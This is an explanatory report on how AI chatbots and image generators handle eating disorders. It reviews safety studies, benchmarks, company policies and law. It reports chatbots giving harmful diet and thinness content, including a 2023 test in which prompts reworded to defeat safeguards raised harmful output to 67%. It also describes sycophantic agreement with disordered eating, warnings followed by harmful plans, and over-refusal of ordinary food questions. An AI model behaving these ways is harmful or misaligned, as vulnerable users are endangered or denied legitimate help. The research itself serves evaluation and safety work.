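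The evidence is stronger for Therabot, a generative chatbot built for mental health treatment. Specialists spent more than 100,000 hours developing it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*. In a randomised trial, adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder used it for four weeks. Eight weeks after the trial began or the treatment ended (accounts differ), weight concerns had fallen further among its users than among people on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing. The high-risk participants also didn't yet have an eating disorder, so the result is weak evidence about treating one. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every generative chatbot will fail as Tessa did.

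The largest recent study of a chatbot in ordinary use is *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026). JEM gives information about eating disorders and offers exercises lasting a few minutes, using scripted replies rather than generating them. During its first six months in each country, JEM had about 8,200 sessions, and 230 users aged 13 or over completed the main survey. More than half of them thought they might have an eating disorder. About 92% found the information they wanted, and 68% said they intended to seek further support.

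Respondents could choose several reasons for coming to the chatbot, but only about one in ten came because chatbots don't judge, and fewer because they weren't ready to talk to a person. Many more came because they had trouble finding information elsewhere. Privacy may therefore matter less to the average user than the interviews suggest, even if it matters a great deal to a few.

Other users rated their mood and body image immediately before and after an exercise. For the exercise on beauty standards, average satisfaction with body size rose from about 21 to 27 out of 100. The low starting point suggests JEM reached people who were very unhappy with their bodies.

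The rise is weak evidence that the exercise worked. There was no control group, and users could easily guess the purpose of the second rating. Respondents also chose to take part, and only about one main survey was completed for every 36 sessions, so people who disliked JEM may have left without completing it. Because the service was anonymous, Sharp and colleagues couldn't find out whether anyone who intended to seek support did so.

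No users reported harm from JEM, though the researchers did not assess every safety outcome. JEM follows a script, so it can't improvise advice as Tessa did, but the script also limits what people can ask. When JEM can't match a typed message to a prepared answer, it replies that it is "just a simple bot", suggests using the buttons, and lists crisis services.

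## How often do AI systems give unsafe answers?

Published rates of unsafe answers about food, weight and bodies range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, what users say about themselves and how strictly graders define "unsafe". Most tests cover only written answers, which is a serious gap for image-based platforms.

### The 2023 test behind the 41% figure

In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that six popular AI tools produced harmful eating disorder content in response to 41% of 180 prompts. Its staff wrote 20 prompts for chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI) and another 20 for image generators (DALL-E, Midjourney and DreamStudio). They then reworded the 20 chatbot prompts to defeat the tools' safeguards and tested the chatbots again. The 41% combines all three sets of results.

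| Test | Harmful responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, plain prompts | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Chatbots, prompts written to defeat safeguards | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| Image generators, plain prompts | 19 of 60 | 32% |

Without the prompts written to defeat safeguards, the total falls to 33 harmful responses out of 120, or 27.5%. The tools differed widely. My AI gave no harmful answers to the plain prompts, ChatGPT gave four and Bard gave ten. Among the image generators, DALL-E produced harmful pictures for two prompts, Midjourney for six and DreamStudio for eleven. Twenty prompts per tool are too few to measure any one tool's failure rate precisely. DALL-E's two failures, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 32%.

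Many of the prompts asked for harmful material outright. The rates therefore measure how often the tools complied with people who wanted such material, and are little guide to how often an ordinary conversation about dinner leads to harmful answers. The group's own staff decided what was harmful, and their report includes no scoring rules. The tools have changed so much that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

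Two of the findings are less dated than the percentages. Of the harmful written answers, 94% came with a warning that the content might be dangerous or advice to see a professional, so a warning is poor evidence that an answer is safe. Only three of the 19 harmful image results carried one. The staff also found people sharing AI-generated thinspiration on an eating disorder forum with more than 500,000 users. One of them planned to make a lot of personalised thinspiration once the generators became good at faces, which they now are.

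### Ordinary requests and risky ones

A request can be dangerous because of what it asks for or because of who is asking. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two using 11,712 prompts, each combining a statement about the user with a request. Neutral statements were about wanting to eat well or lose weight, while risky ones disclosed an eating disorder or were misleading about who was asking and why. Neutral requests were for an ordinary meal suggestion or advice on whether the user could eat a particular food, and risky ones were for a very restrictive meal plan or permission to eat something that isn't food.

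The researchers sent every prompt to three small models that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. A clinician who specialises in eating disorders and co-wrote the paper then rated 268 of the answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows how many were unsafe.

| Statement about the user | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 1 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 7 of 23 |
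| Neutral | Risky | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Risky | Neutral | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| Risky | Risky | 15 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 9 of 23 |

According to the paper's summary, up to about 30% of answers to neutral prompts were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. The 30% comes from Gemma and Llama, and the 68.2% from Qwen alone when both parts of the prompt were risky. Qwen did worse on ordinary requests from users in risky contexts, giving unsafe answers to 91% of them. With the three models combined, 22% of answers were unsafe when both parts of the prompt were neutral and 36% when both were risky.

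The combined rate was highest, at 71%, when the request was risky but the user had said nothing worrying. All three models seem to have responded more to the mention of an illness than to the request. Across the full set of prompts, Gemma refused 94% of ordinary requests that followed a risky statement, but only 2% of risky requests that followed a neutral one. A model that behaves like this would give little protection to someone who hides an eating disorder or hasn't recognised it.

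Gemma had a perfect record with risky statements, but it also refused all 23 ordinary requests in that part of the clinician's sample. The clinician rated every full refusal in the study as safe, so a model that refused to discuss food with anyone would get a perfect score. The eating disorder specialists whom Pucci and colleagues consulted did not recommend refusing every request. They thought that simply sending people to an official factsheet might do little for an isolated person looking for reassurance.

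The paper's figure of 44.7% safe answers covers only the 208 answers that gave some advice, not the 60 full refusals. Of all 268 answers, 153 (57%) were safe.

The clinician's sample also doesn't match the full set of prompts. Using software they wrote to detect refusals, the researchers found that Qwen refused 70% of the prompts in which both parts were risky, but the sample contains no refusals by Qwen. If refusals are safe, at most about 30% of Qwen's answers to such prompts in the full set could have been unsafe, less than half the 68.2% in the summary. The mix of requests probably explains the difference. In the full set, 83% of prompts asked for permission to eat something, and Qwen refused many of these, but it almost always supplied a meal plan or suggestion when asked for one. An overall rate from an invented set of prompts depends on how many of each kind the researchers chose to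 include.

The clinician also applied a much stricter standard than most readers would. An answer was unsafe if it could plausibly sustain restrictive, compulsive or reassurance-seeking eating, even if it included disclaimers. Comments about portion size or moderation could be enough. This standard is sensible for people who are ill, but an answer rated unsafe under it may be far milder than a harmful one in the 2023 test.

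The paper's automated measure is harder to defend. Pucci and colleagues counted words that they associate with "food noise", meaning persistent and unwelcome thoughts about food, and treated the count as a useful proxy for safety. Their word lists include "carrots", "eggs" and "sliced", so almost any lunch suggestion would add to the count. Such words made up about 9% of the answers when both parts of the prompt were neutral and between 0.5% and 3% when both were risky. Much of that drop could reflect refusals, which seldom contain these words.

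In written comments, the clinician identified a pattern that the researchers call disclaimer-compliance, in which a model recommends a doctor or dietitian and then supplies the plan anyway. It was rare, with only ten partial refusals among the 268 answers. But the same combination of warning and harmful content was common in 2023, and a quick reader or simple grading software could mistake such an answer for a cautious one.

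### Real questions from invented users

*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 97 questions that people had posted on an online eating disorder forum. The researchers, a university team and not the engineers who built Pinterest Canvas, sent each post to every model once alone and once with each of 16 short user profiles, which produced 4,947 answers. The models were Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and GLM-5.2, which are newer and larger than those in Pucci and colleagues' study.

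The profiles imitated those of social media accounts in pro-eating-disorder communities. Each disclosed two of three characteristics: race, gender and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). About 70% also indicated an eating disorder, for example by mentioning a relapse. The forum question stayed the same, so the researchers could see how the answer changed with the profile.

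Anthropic's Claude model graded each answer as low, medium or high risk in each of the seven categories that Winecoff and Klyman developed with specialists. High-risk grades were about twice as common when the models received only the question. The posts often contained the forum's jargon or other signs of illness, but the models often failed to act on them. Profiles that openly mentioned an eating disorder raised average safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100.

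The models did worst in the categories of general diet and health advice and encouraging disordered behaviour, and best in the category of hiding symptoms. Scores in one category, narrow views of eating disorders, fell when a profile was present. The profiles may have given the models more chances to fail there, because a response has to account for a user who doesn't fit the stereotype.

Wang and colleagues found that the models refused only 0.04% of the time, whereas Pucci and colleagues' software classified 64% of answers as total refusals. The newer models may well refuse less, but the two teams also defined refusal differently. Wang and colleagues counted only flat refusals with no further engagement, and graded an answer as low risk if it declined to give a diet plan, explained why and offered support. Pucci and colleagues' software counted any answer that declined the request without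 supplying usable advice, including one that sent the user to a doctor. The 0.04% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models almost never declined a request.

### What a score of 79% can hide

Wang and colleagues turned the seven grades into a single score by giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high, then dividing the total by the maximum of 14. For example, an answer that is low risk in five categories, medium in one and high in one gets 5 × 2 + 1 + 0 = 11 points out of 14, or 79%.

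An answer with one high-risk grade can score 11 points, even though that grade could stand for instructions that make someone's illness worse. An answer with four low grades and three medium ones also scores 11, so the formula rates the two as equally safe, although the judge found nothing high-risk in the second. Few questions touch on all seven risks, which also affects the scores. An answer to a question about exercise is unlikely to help anyone hide symptoms, so it may earn full marks in that category even though the question didn't test for that risk.

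With profiles, GLM scored 83% on average, Gemma 80% and Qwen 68%. Without profiles, each scored six to eight points lower. These averages are useful for comparing models or conditions, but the share of high-risk grades is a better measure of danger.

The scores also depend on how accurately Claude graded the answers. As a check, a clinician graded 90 of them, which produced 628 grades to compare with Claude's. Claude's grade matched the clinician's exactly in 74% of cases, indicated a lower risk in 18% and a higher risk in 7%.

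Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77. The researchers used a version that counts confusing low with high risk as a larger error than confusing neighbouring grades. Agreement was highest on negative beliefs about oneself, at 0.82, and lowest on narrow views of eating disorders, at 0.54. It was also fairly low on hiding symptoms, at 0.62, where Claude underestimated the risk in a quarter of cases. The models' best category was therefore one of those in which the judge was least reliable.

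If every disagreement was by a single grade, the clinician's scores would average about five or six points lower than Claude's, a gap nearly as large as the effect of adding a profile. But there was only one clinician, and another might have been more lenient. The clinician also saw the answers without the forum posts, although the grading rules required attention to signs of vulnerability in those posts. Some of the disagreement may come from the missing posts and not from poor judgement by either grader.

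### Unequal protection

In Wang and colleagues' study, the safety of answers varied most with the user's body size. Answers to low-BMI profiles scored about 15 points higher for safety than answers to high-BMI profiles with Gemma and GLM, and 25 points higher with Qwen. Fifteen points is roughly the difference between a high-risk and a low-risk grade in one category. Women received safer answers than men, and white users received safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below five points. Answers to Black and Asian users were about equally safe.

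The researchers interpret these results as reflecting the stereotype of the patient as thin, white and female. The body size comparison is hard to interpret, however, because the profiles stated a goal BMI as well as a current one. Every low-BMI user was therefore already dangerously thin and wanted to become thinner. A good clinician would also treat that as an emergency and respond more urgently, so some of the gap is appropriate, but the study can't show how much.

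The models were probably less cautious with larger people even after they had disclosed an eating disorder, which could do real harm to people with atypical anorexia. High-BMI users were asking the same questions from the same forum, and most of their profiles also indicated an eating disorder. If the models had treated large and small users equally when a profile mentioned the illness, the remaining 30% of profiles would have needed a gap of about 50 points to produce the average gap of 15.

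The clinician graded only answers to questions without profiles, so nobody has tested how reliably Claude graded the answers used to compare results by body size, gender and race. Claude also had access to the profiles, so any bias of its own could have made the gaps look smaller or larger than they were.

AI systems performed much better when tested on recognising eating disorders. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.4 with a description of a person who was restricting food, changing only the person's weight. ChatGPT identified a definite or possible eating disorder in 100% of answers when the person's weight was low or average, and in 90% when it was higher. Clinicians given the case in earlier research did so 47%, 21% and 16% of the time, respectively. ChatGPT recommended specialised treatment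 every time, at every weight, while no more than 35% of clinicians did. Supplementary tests of Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 gave similar results.

These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' because the tasks were different. A prompt that describes a case and asks what the problem is implies that there is one, whereas a forum user who asks for help losing weight implies that the problem is their weight. A model may identify the illness from a case description and still help the forum user diet. The studies also used different models, and nobody has yet tested the same commercial model on both tasks. The comparison with clinicians still matters, because a chatbot that misses an eating disorder in a larger person may be no worse than the doctor that person would otherwise have seen.

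Evidence on gender is less consistent. In Pucci and colleagues' full set of prompts, Llama fully refused 67% of prompts from users who said they were men, 57% from women and 47% from nonbinary people. Qwen and Gemma showed much smaller differences. But all three of Wang and colleagues' models gave men slightly less safe answers. An older experiment by Schnepper and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 gave men with anorexia or bulimia lower scores for mental quality of life than women with matching case descriptions. The three studies measured different things, so they don't establish a general bias for or against men.

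Refusals also varied with the illness mentioned in the prompt. Llama refused 82% of prompts that mentioned anorexia nervosa but only 41% of those that mentioned binge-eating disorder, which is more common. Pucci and colleagues suggest that models protect people better when their illness appears often in training data. That would fit the results, but the researchers didn't examine the training data.

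### Longer conversations with commercial chatbots

Pucci et al. and Wang et al. tested single answers from open models, whereas most people use commercial chatbots, often in longer conversations. Wang et al. tried longer conversations with simulated users in a pilot, but the simulated users kept steering away from the original question.

mPACT-ED, a benchmark from the Seattle company mpathic, relies on clinicians instead. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) explains that licensed clinicians wrote conversations in which signs of risk are sometimes obvious and sometimes subtle. Other trained clinicians then judged whether each model noticed the risk, understood it and responded well, with more weight on the most serious scenarios. Such grading is slow and expensive, but it avoids having one language model mark another's work.

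The company tested six leading models on suicide and eating disorders, and they did worse on eating disorders. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, their scores clustered around a neutral baseline. The scoring counts both helpful and harmful behaviour, which suggests the two roughly cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates of harmful behaviour. GPT-5.2 was good at being supportive but was the most likely to give harmful or risky information. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when the risk was high than when it was subtle.

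In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of the company, partly blamed sycophancy. Unlike most talk of suicide, talk of disordered eating can sound like discipline or healthy living, so a sycophantic model can more easily go along with it. She also said advice tends to get worse as conversations go on.

mpathic earns money from AI laboratories whose models it may test, and it discloses this. The company has an interest in showing that models need more of the work it sells, and perhaps also in not offending its customers. Its public summaries rank the models on eating disorders but don't give the percentage of unsafe answers.

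Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reached a similar conclusion without reporting rates. The organisation, which reviews media and technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford. Testers posed as teenagers with 13 mental health conditions in conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots handled short, explicit statements about suicide fairly well but missed warning signs of other conditions, including disordered eating, and did worse as conversations got longer.

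In one exchange, a tester described a symptom of bulimia and Meta AI correctly said that it could be a sign of disordered eating. The tester then blamed an upset stomach, and Meta AI dropped the subject. Claude treated another tester's pain after eating as a digestive complaint, though it said the tester shouldn't be trying to lose weight. A doctor might also have considered a digestive cause first. The testers chose these few examples of how a chatbot can fail, so the examples can't show how often failures happen.

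Common Sense Media's *Claude* (2026) was more positive about newer versions, rating the assistant a moderate risk for teenagers. Claude kept to its safety limits within a conversation even when testers pushed back. But its caution often disappeared in a new chat, and it sometimes warned against something and then gave instructions for it. The tests covered body image, but the published review doesn't report a separate result for eating disorders. The loss of caution could matter a great deal for people who are ill, given how much Wang and colleagues' models depended on disclosure. If someone mentions an eating disorder in one chat, the assistant may still treat them as an ordinary dieter in the next.

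*We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, from the open benchmark KORA, reports that models failed in nearly half of the scenarios on average. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's, and OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart. These scores cover about 25 kinds of risk. KORA puts eating disorders in the same category as suicide and self-harm, so even its score for that category can't show how a model handles eating disorders specifically. Models tend to respond better to explicit talk of suicide, so a combined score could hide poor answers about food.

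KORA's separate test of 11 consumer apps has the same problem, with far less data. KORA held four simulated conversations per risk with each app, so a single failure changes an app's score for that risk by 25 percentage points. It ran the tests in the United States and in English. KORA's *we evaluated the ai apps kids use* acknowledges that short conversations miss the effects of weeks of use.

Some research examines what goes wrong in AI answers but does not try to measure how often. In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim and colleagues (2026) had GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral models answer 3,634 posts from Reddit communities on eating disorders and compared the answers with replies written by people. Wang and colleagues report that the clinical part of the study found that some answers reinforced disordered behaviour, gave overly general health advice or missed emotional cues.

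AI companies have since released newer models than those tested. These may do better, but the benchmarks suggest that safer answers about suicide don't automatically carry over to eating disorders.

### Requests for pictures

The only failure rates for image requests in this research date from 2023 and cover three generators, each tested with 20 prompts. The later studies by Pucci and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues tested written answers, as did KORA's benchmark of 32 models. A good score on written answers is little guide to what a company's image generator will produce. Claude, which did best on eating disorders in mpathic's tests, doesn't generate images.

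Common Sense Media found that Sora, OpenAI's video app, let users make light-hearted videos about eating disorders with no warnings or crisis resources. This shows that the app's safeguards could fail, but the organisation didn't report how many attempts to make such videos succeeded.

None of these studies measured how often current image generators produce an extremely thin body on request. None tested whether a photo-editing tool would slim a user's own photo, or whether it would eventually refuse if asked repeatedly. None tested whether an assistant that retrieves existing pictures, as Pinterest's does, shows more very thin bodies to users whose boards are already full of them. The audits of image generators described earlier mostly examined the bodies that appear by default, not how the systems respond to requests for thinness. Wang and colleagues' grading rules describe what a high-risk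 picture would look like, but the team applied them only to text.

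## What do company rules and the law require?

Most of the rules that apply to idealised images forbid promoting eating disorders, and a few also forbid presenting certain bodies as an ideal. Hardly any of them clearly cover an adult who asks for a picture of a very thin woman in a summer dress and never mentions food or illness.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. Companies must obey a statute, and a regulator or court can punish them if they don't. A regulator's guidance usually describes one way of complying, and companies may choose another. A company's usage policy is a contract that mostly limits what its customers may do. Its description of how a model should behave is a promise that it can rewrite at will, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published new versions of theirs in October 2026.

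### Pinterest is stricter with advertisers than with users

Pinterest's *Community guidelines* exclude content that "displays, rationalises or encourages" eating disorders, and the company removes such content or limits its spread. The word "displays" extends the rule to pictures that show an illness without recommending it. Pinterest told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in evidence that it prohibits content promoting disordered eating as harmful to users of all ages. Its harassment policy also covers body shaming and manipulated pictures meant to degrade someone, according to Pinterest's *California AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)*.

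The ban depends on what a picture shows or encourages, so it should apply to an AI-generated Pin as much as to a photograph. It is less clear how the ban applies to Pinterest's own assistant. The company wrote the guidelines for people who post, and it enforces them by acting against Pins and accounts. The assistant's replies to individual users are not Pins and do not come from a user's account.

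The ban probably has little effect on ordinary pictures of thin people. A moderator couldn't classify a photo of a thin model in a coat as displaying an eating disorder, even if somebody has saved it as thinspiration. In Techdirt's *Putting Pinners First*, Pinterest describes re-examining its approach to thinspiration and unhealthy diets, partly to understand how a site full of images might perpetuate stereotypes about the ideal body.

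Pinterest's advertising rules go further. From 1 July 2021, Pinterest (2021) prohibited "all ads with weight loss language and imagery". The policy also banned weight loss testimonials, references to body mass index, and imagery that "idealizes or denigrates certain body types". Earlier rules had barred diet pills, before-and-after pictures and ads for liposuction. Pinterest still allowed ads for fitness services and healthy habits if the ads didn't focus on weight loss. NEDA, the charity behind the Tessa chatbot, advised on the change.

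Pinterest called itself the only major platform to ban all weight-loss advertisements, as quoted in *Pinterest bans weight loss ads* (Morris, 2021). Instagram and Facebook had already restricted advertisements for "miracle" diets and weight-loss products, according to MPR News' *Pinterest bans all weight loss ads* (2021). Those restrictions targeted implausible products rather than all weight-loss advertising.

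Pinterest's clause about idealised body types comes closest to a rule against the thin ideal. A strict reading would exclude much fashion advertising, so Pinterest presumably applies the clause only to advertisements that present a type of body as the goal. The clause also covers only paid advertisements, so users can still save a diet plan that Pinterest would not accept as an advertisement, and the assistant can still draw on what users have saved.

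Pinterest said in the same announcement that it blocks results for searches related to eating disorders and directs people to expert organisations. This safeguard depends on the user's words, so it isn't triggered when someone asks for slim-fitting summer outfits and then for more pictures like the third one.

### TikTok, Meta and Google

TikTok forbids posts that show or promote disordered eating or dangerous ways of losing weight, whatever the viewer's age. It keeps some milder content about weight management away from users under 18 and out of its main feed.

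Meta also removes posts that encourage eating disorders. Its unusually specific rule on pictures bans images that focus on features such as protruding bones when the images appear with terms associated with eating disorders. Moderators can apply this rule fairly consistently, but the same picture can stay up without those terms. That helps explain why most of the sensitive content in Meta's confidential study of teenagers broke no rule. Meta is stricter with teenagers and hides posts about eating disorders from them, even posts written by friends. In 2025 it said that its AI would stop discussing disordered eating with teenagers and direct them to expert help.

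Google's guidelines for its Gemini assistant treat eating disorders as a form of self-harm and rule out instructions for them, but that rule does not cover a request for a picture of an ideal body. Since 2023, YouTube, which Google owns, has limited how often its recommendations to teenagers include videos that idealise particular body weights or fitness levels. Limiting repetition while allowing each video fits the evidence on feeds, where the worry is a stream of similar content more than any single item. To apply a similar limit, an image generator that made one picture at a time would have to keep count of a user's requests.

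### OpenAI's rules change at 18

OpenAI forbids all users from promoting or facilitating disordered eating, but its rules on body ideals mostly concern minors. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17 as part of the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. The company wants its models to take "extra care" with body image and disordered eating, offer teenagers safer alternatives and encourage them to find support offline. These principles describe intended behaviour, so an answer that falls short of them does not necessarily break any law.

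Some of the company's other documents are more specific. In its Teen Safety Blueprint, a set of proposals from November 2025, OpenAI opposes reinforcing harmful body ideals through ratings of looks, comparisons of bodies or coaching in restrictive diets. When it introduced software to estimate users' ages in January 2026, it listed extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting and body shaming among the content it would reduce for teenagers. Because a picture can promote an extreme beauty standard without mentioning illness, the January commitment is one of the few published ones that could cover an ordinary-looking image request, though only from a teenager.

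OpenAI also offers rules for other companies to use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced six policies, including one on "harmful body ideals and behaviors". A developer gives the policy and a piece of content to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download, and the model classifies whether the content breaks the policy. Developers can use this to filter content as it appears or to check posts that are already online. The model processes only text, so it could check a request or a caption but not the body in the resulting image. The policies are voluntary, and OpenAI calls them a starting point and acknowledges that they don't include all of its internal rules.

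In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of the chatbot with protections on eating disorders switched on by default. Users enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI had earlier said it would treat people as minors when it was unsure of their age, and let adults prove theirs. Parents with linked accounts will receive alerts related to eating disorders as well as the existing safety alerts. The company limits what these alerts reveal, which partly addresses the conflict between a teenager's privacy and a parent's chance to notice an illness.

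Outsiders have begun to check these promises. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* welcomed the alerts, but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well the company detected teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in October that the organisation had tested the product, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk. That judgement covers the product as a whole and doesn't measure how it handles eating disorders.

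OpenAI's general rules apply to adults. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" where safe and feasible. It preferred instructions that users could override, partly to avoid paternalism, but allowed itself to vary some rules by age. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. These two values can conflict when an adult asks for a dangerously thin body.

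### Anthropic's rule on idealised bodies

Anthropic's main rules on this subject are the same for adults and minors. Its *Usage Policy* forbids promoting or facilitating eating disorders, including by asking for methods. It separately forbids content that promotes "harmful idealization of body weight, shape, or type", such as ranking or criticising people's bodies by size, or treating weight as a measure of someone's worth or discipline. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current version in October, and it took effect on 12 November 2026.

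In 2024 Anthropic worded the rule differently, prohibiting behaviour that promoted "unhealthy or unattainable body image or beauty standards". The word "unattainable" suited generated pictures well, because a generator can draw a body that nobody could have. Under the present wording, someone has to judge whether the idealisation is harmful, and the policy gives examples but no definition.

Claude doesn't generate images, but the policy also binds businesses that build products on Claude. A shop that used Claude to write instructions for an image generator, or captions for the results, would have to follow the rule on idealised bodies. The policy's extra safeguards for medical advice would probably not apply to most of the shop's work. They require a qualified person to review individual advice on diagnosing or treating an illness, including a mental illness, but exempt general education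 about nutrition and exercise.

Someone with anorexia who asks for ways to eat less is breaking Anthropic's policy, just as a website that publishes such methods would be, even though asking may be a symptom of the illness. Anthropic reserves the right to warn or suspend users who break the policy, but says that being blocked by its automatic safeguards doesn't in itself mean a user has done so.

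The last column of this table is an interpretation of the wording, since companies publish little about how they apply these rules to borderline pictures.

| Rule | What it covers | Whom it protects | An image request that never mentions illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, posts | Displaying, rationalising or encouraging eating disorders | Everyone | Rarely covered |
| Pinterest, advertisements | Weight loss and idealised body types | Everyone | Not covered unless the picture becomes an advertisement |
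| TikTok, posts | Showing or promoting disordered eating, with limits on milder content | Everyone, with extra limits for minors | Rarely covered |
| Meta, posts | Encouraging eating disorders, and some pictures posted with related terms | Everyone, with extra limits for minors | Rarely covered |
| Google, Gemini | Instructions for eating disorders | Everyone | Not covered |
| OpenAI, general rules | Promoting or facilitating disordered eating | Everyone | Rarely covered |
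| OpenAI, teen rules | Extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting and body shaming | Users believed to be under 18 | Covered if the picture is extreme |
| Anthropic | Eating disorders, methods, harmful ideals and ranking bodies | Everyone | Possibly covered, but Claude makes no images |

### British law protects children from eating disorder content

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes part of this a legal duty. The Act places content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" an eating disorder in the class of lawful content it treats as most harmful to children, along with pornography and similar content about suicide and self-harm. This includes content about behaviours associated with an eating disorder, so a post can qualify even if nobody involved has a diagnosis. Social media services that children are likely to use must have proportionate systems designed to prevent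 children from encountering such content. Services that allow it for adults must also check ages by a highly effective method.

These duties took effect in July 2025. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The measures recommended in Ofcom's codes of practice include keeping this content out of children's feeds. A company that follows the codes is treated as complying with the duties, but companies may comply in other ways.

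Ofcom also says services should consider the risk from content that shames or stigmatises people's bodies. A flattering photo of a thin model does not do this, so the British rules apply more readily to insults about large bodies than to admiration for thin ones, although both can convey the same ideal.

In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom explained how the Act applies to generative AI. A generated picture that one user shares with others counts as user content, just like a photograph. The Act also covers chatbots that users create for one another, such as the eating disorder "coaches" described earlier, and AI tools that search several websites. An assistant that makes a picture for one person, without searching the web or letting users share the result, can fall outside the Act. Much of the private editing that worries eating disorder specialists is of this kind. In February 2026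 the government announced plans to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This change alone wouldn't cover pictures of very thin adults, because they are legal.

### European rules on minors and labels

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. This duty is binding but very general, and unlike the British Act, the EU's doesn't list eating disorder content. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to meet the duty. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when judging whether platforms comply. Its recommendations include switching off by default any filters linked to poor body image or self-esteem, and not activating AI chatbots automatically for minors.

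The filter recommendation is unusual because it applies to a child who has shown no sign of illness and asked for nothing dangerous. It would most obviously cover a photo editor that slims the user's face or waist. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Pinterest, also have a binding duty to assess and reduce serious risks to people's physical and mental well-being. This duty covers adults as well, but it concerns the design of the whole service, not how a company must answer any particular request.

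Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide image generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. An amendment passed in July gave generators already on the market a few extra months to comply. The requirement does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's picture. Tools that smooth skin may therefore be exempt, but tools that redraw someone's body probably aren't.

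Viewers often won't see such a mark. The Act requires a visible disclosure for deepfakes, which it defines as generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. It is doubtful whether an invented fitness model qualifies, because she may not resemble any real person. People who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons are exempt from the disclosure requirement.

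### American state laws and the 2026 verdicts

US states have mostly legislated on companion chatbots, which are designed to hold humanlike conversations and meet social needs. A California law in force since January 2026 requires their operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to regularly remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. The law doesn't name eating disorders. A stricter bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage disordered eating, among other harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the same day he signed the other into law. Washington State went further with a 2026 law that will require operators, from 2027, to look for signs of self-harm, including eating disorders.

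Most of these laws probably wouldn't cover a shopping assistant. California's law excludes bots used only for customer service, and an assistant that finds dresses doesn't obviously meet a user's social needs. An assistant that remembers a user's plans and chats about them over several weeks would be harder to classify.

Lawsuits have put more pressure on companies than these statutes have. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over the design of the apps instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. She said the apps had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia. The jury awarded $6 million in total. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury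 ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about the sexual exploitation of children and what the company had told the public about safety.

Neither verdict makes it unlawful to show someone a thin body, and a jury's decision doesn't bind other courts. The Los Angeles case matters because the jury accepted that an app's design can injure a young user even when the law protects the company from liability for individual posts. It is unsettled whether the same protection covers answers or pictures that a company's own AI produces, but the argument for it is weaker because no other user created the content. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI already faces multiple lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths.

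### Retouched photographs and very thin models

Some countries regulate idealised images of bodies directly, but only in advertising. Since October 2017, France has required a notice on commercial photographs digitally edited to make a model's figure thinner or larger, with fines starting at €37,500. It also requires working models to have a medical certificate, but this safeguard has no use for AI-generated models. A 2023 French law on influencers set out notices for their commercial posts, with separate wording for AI-generated images. The government amended that law in 2024 to fit EU rules.

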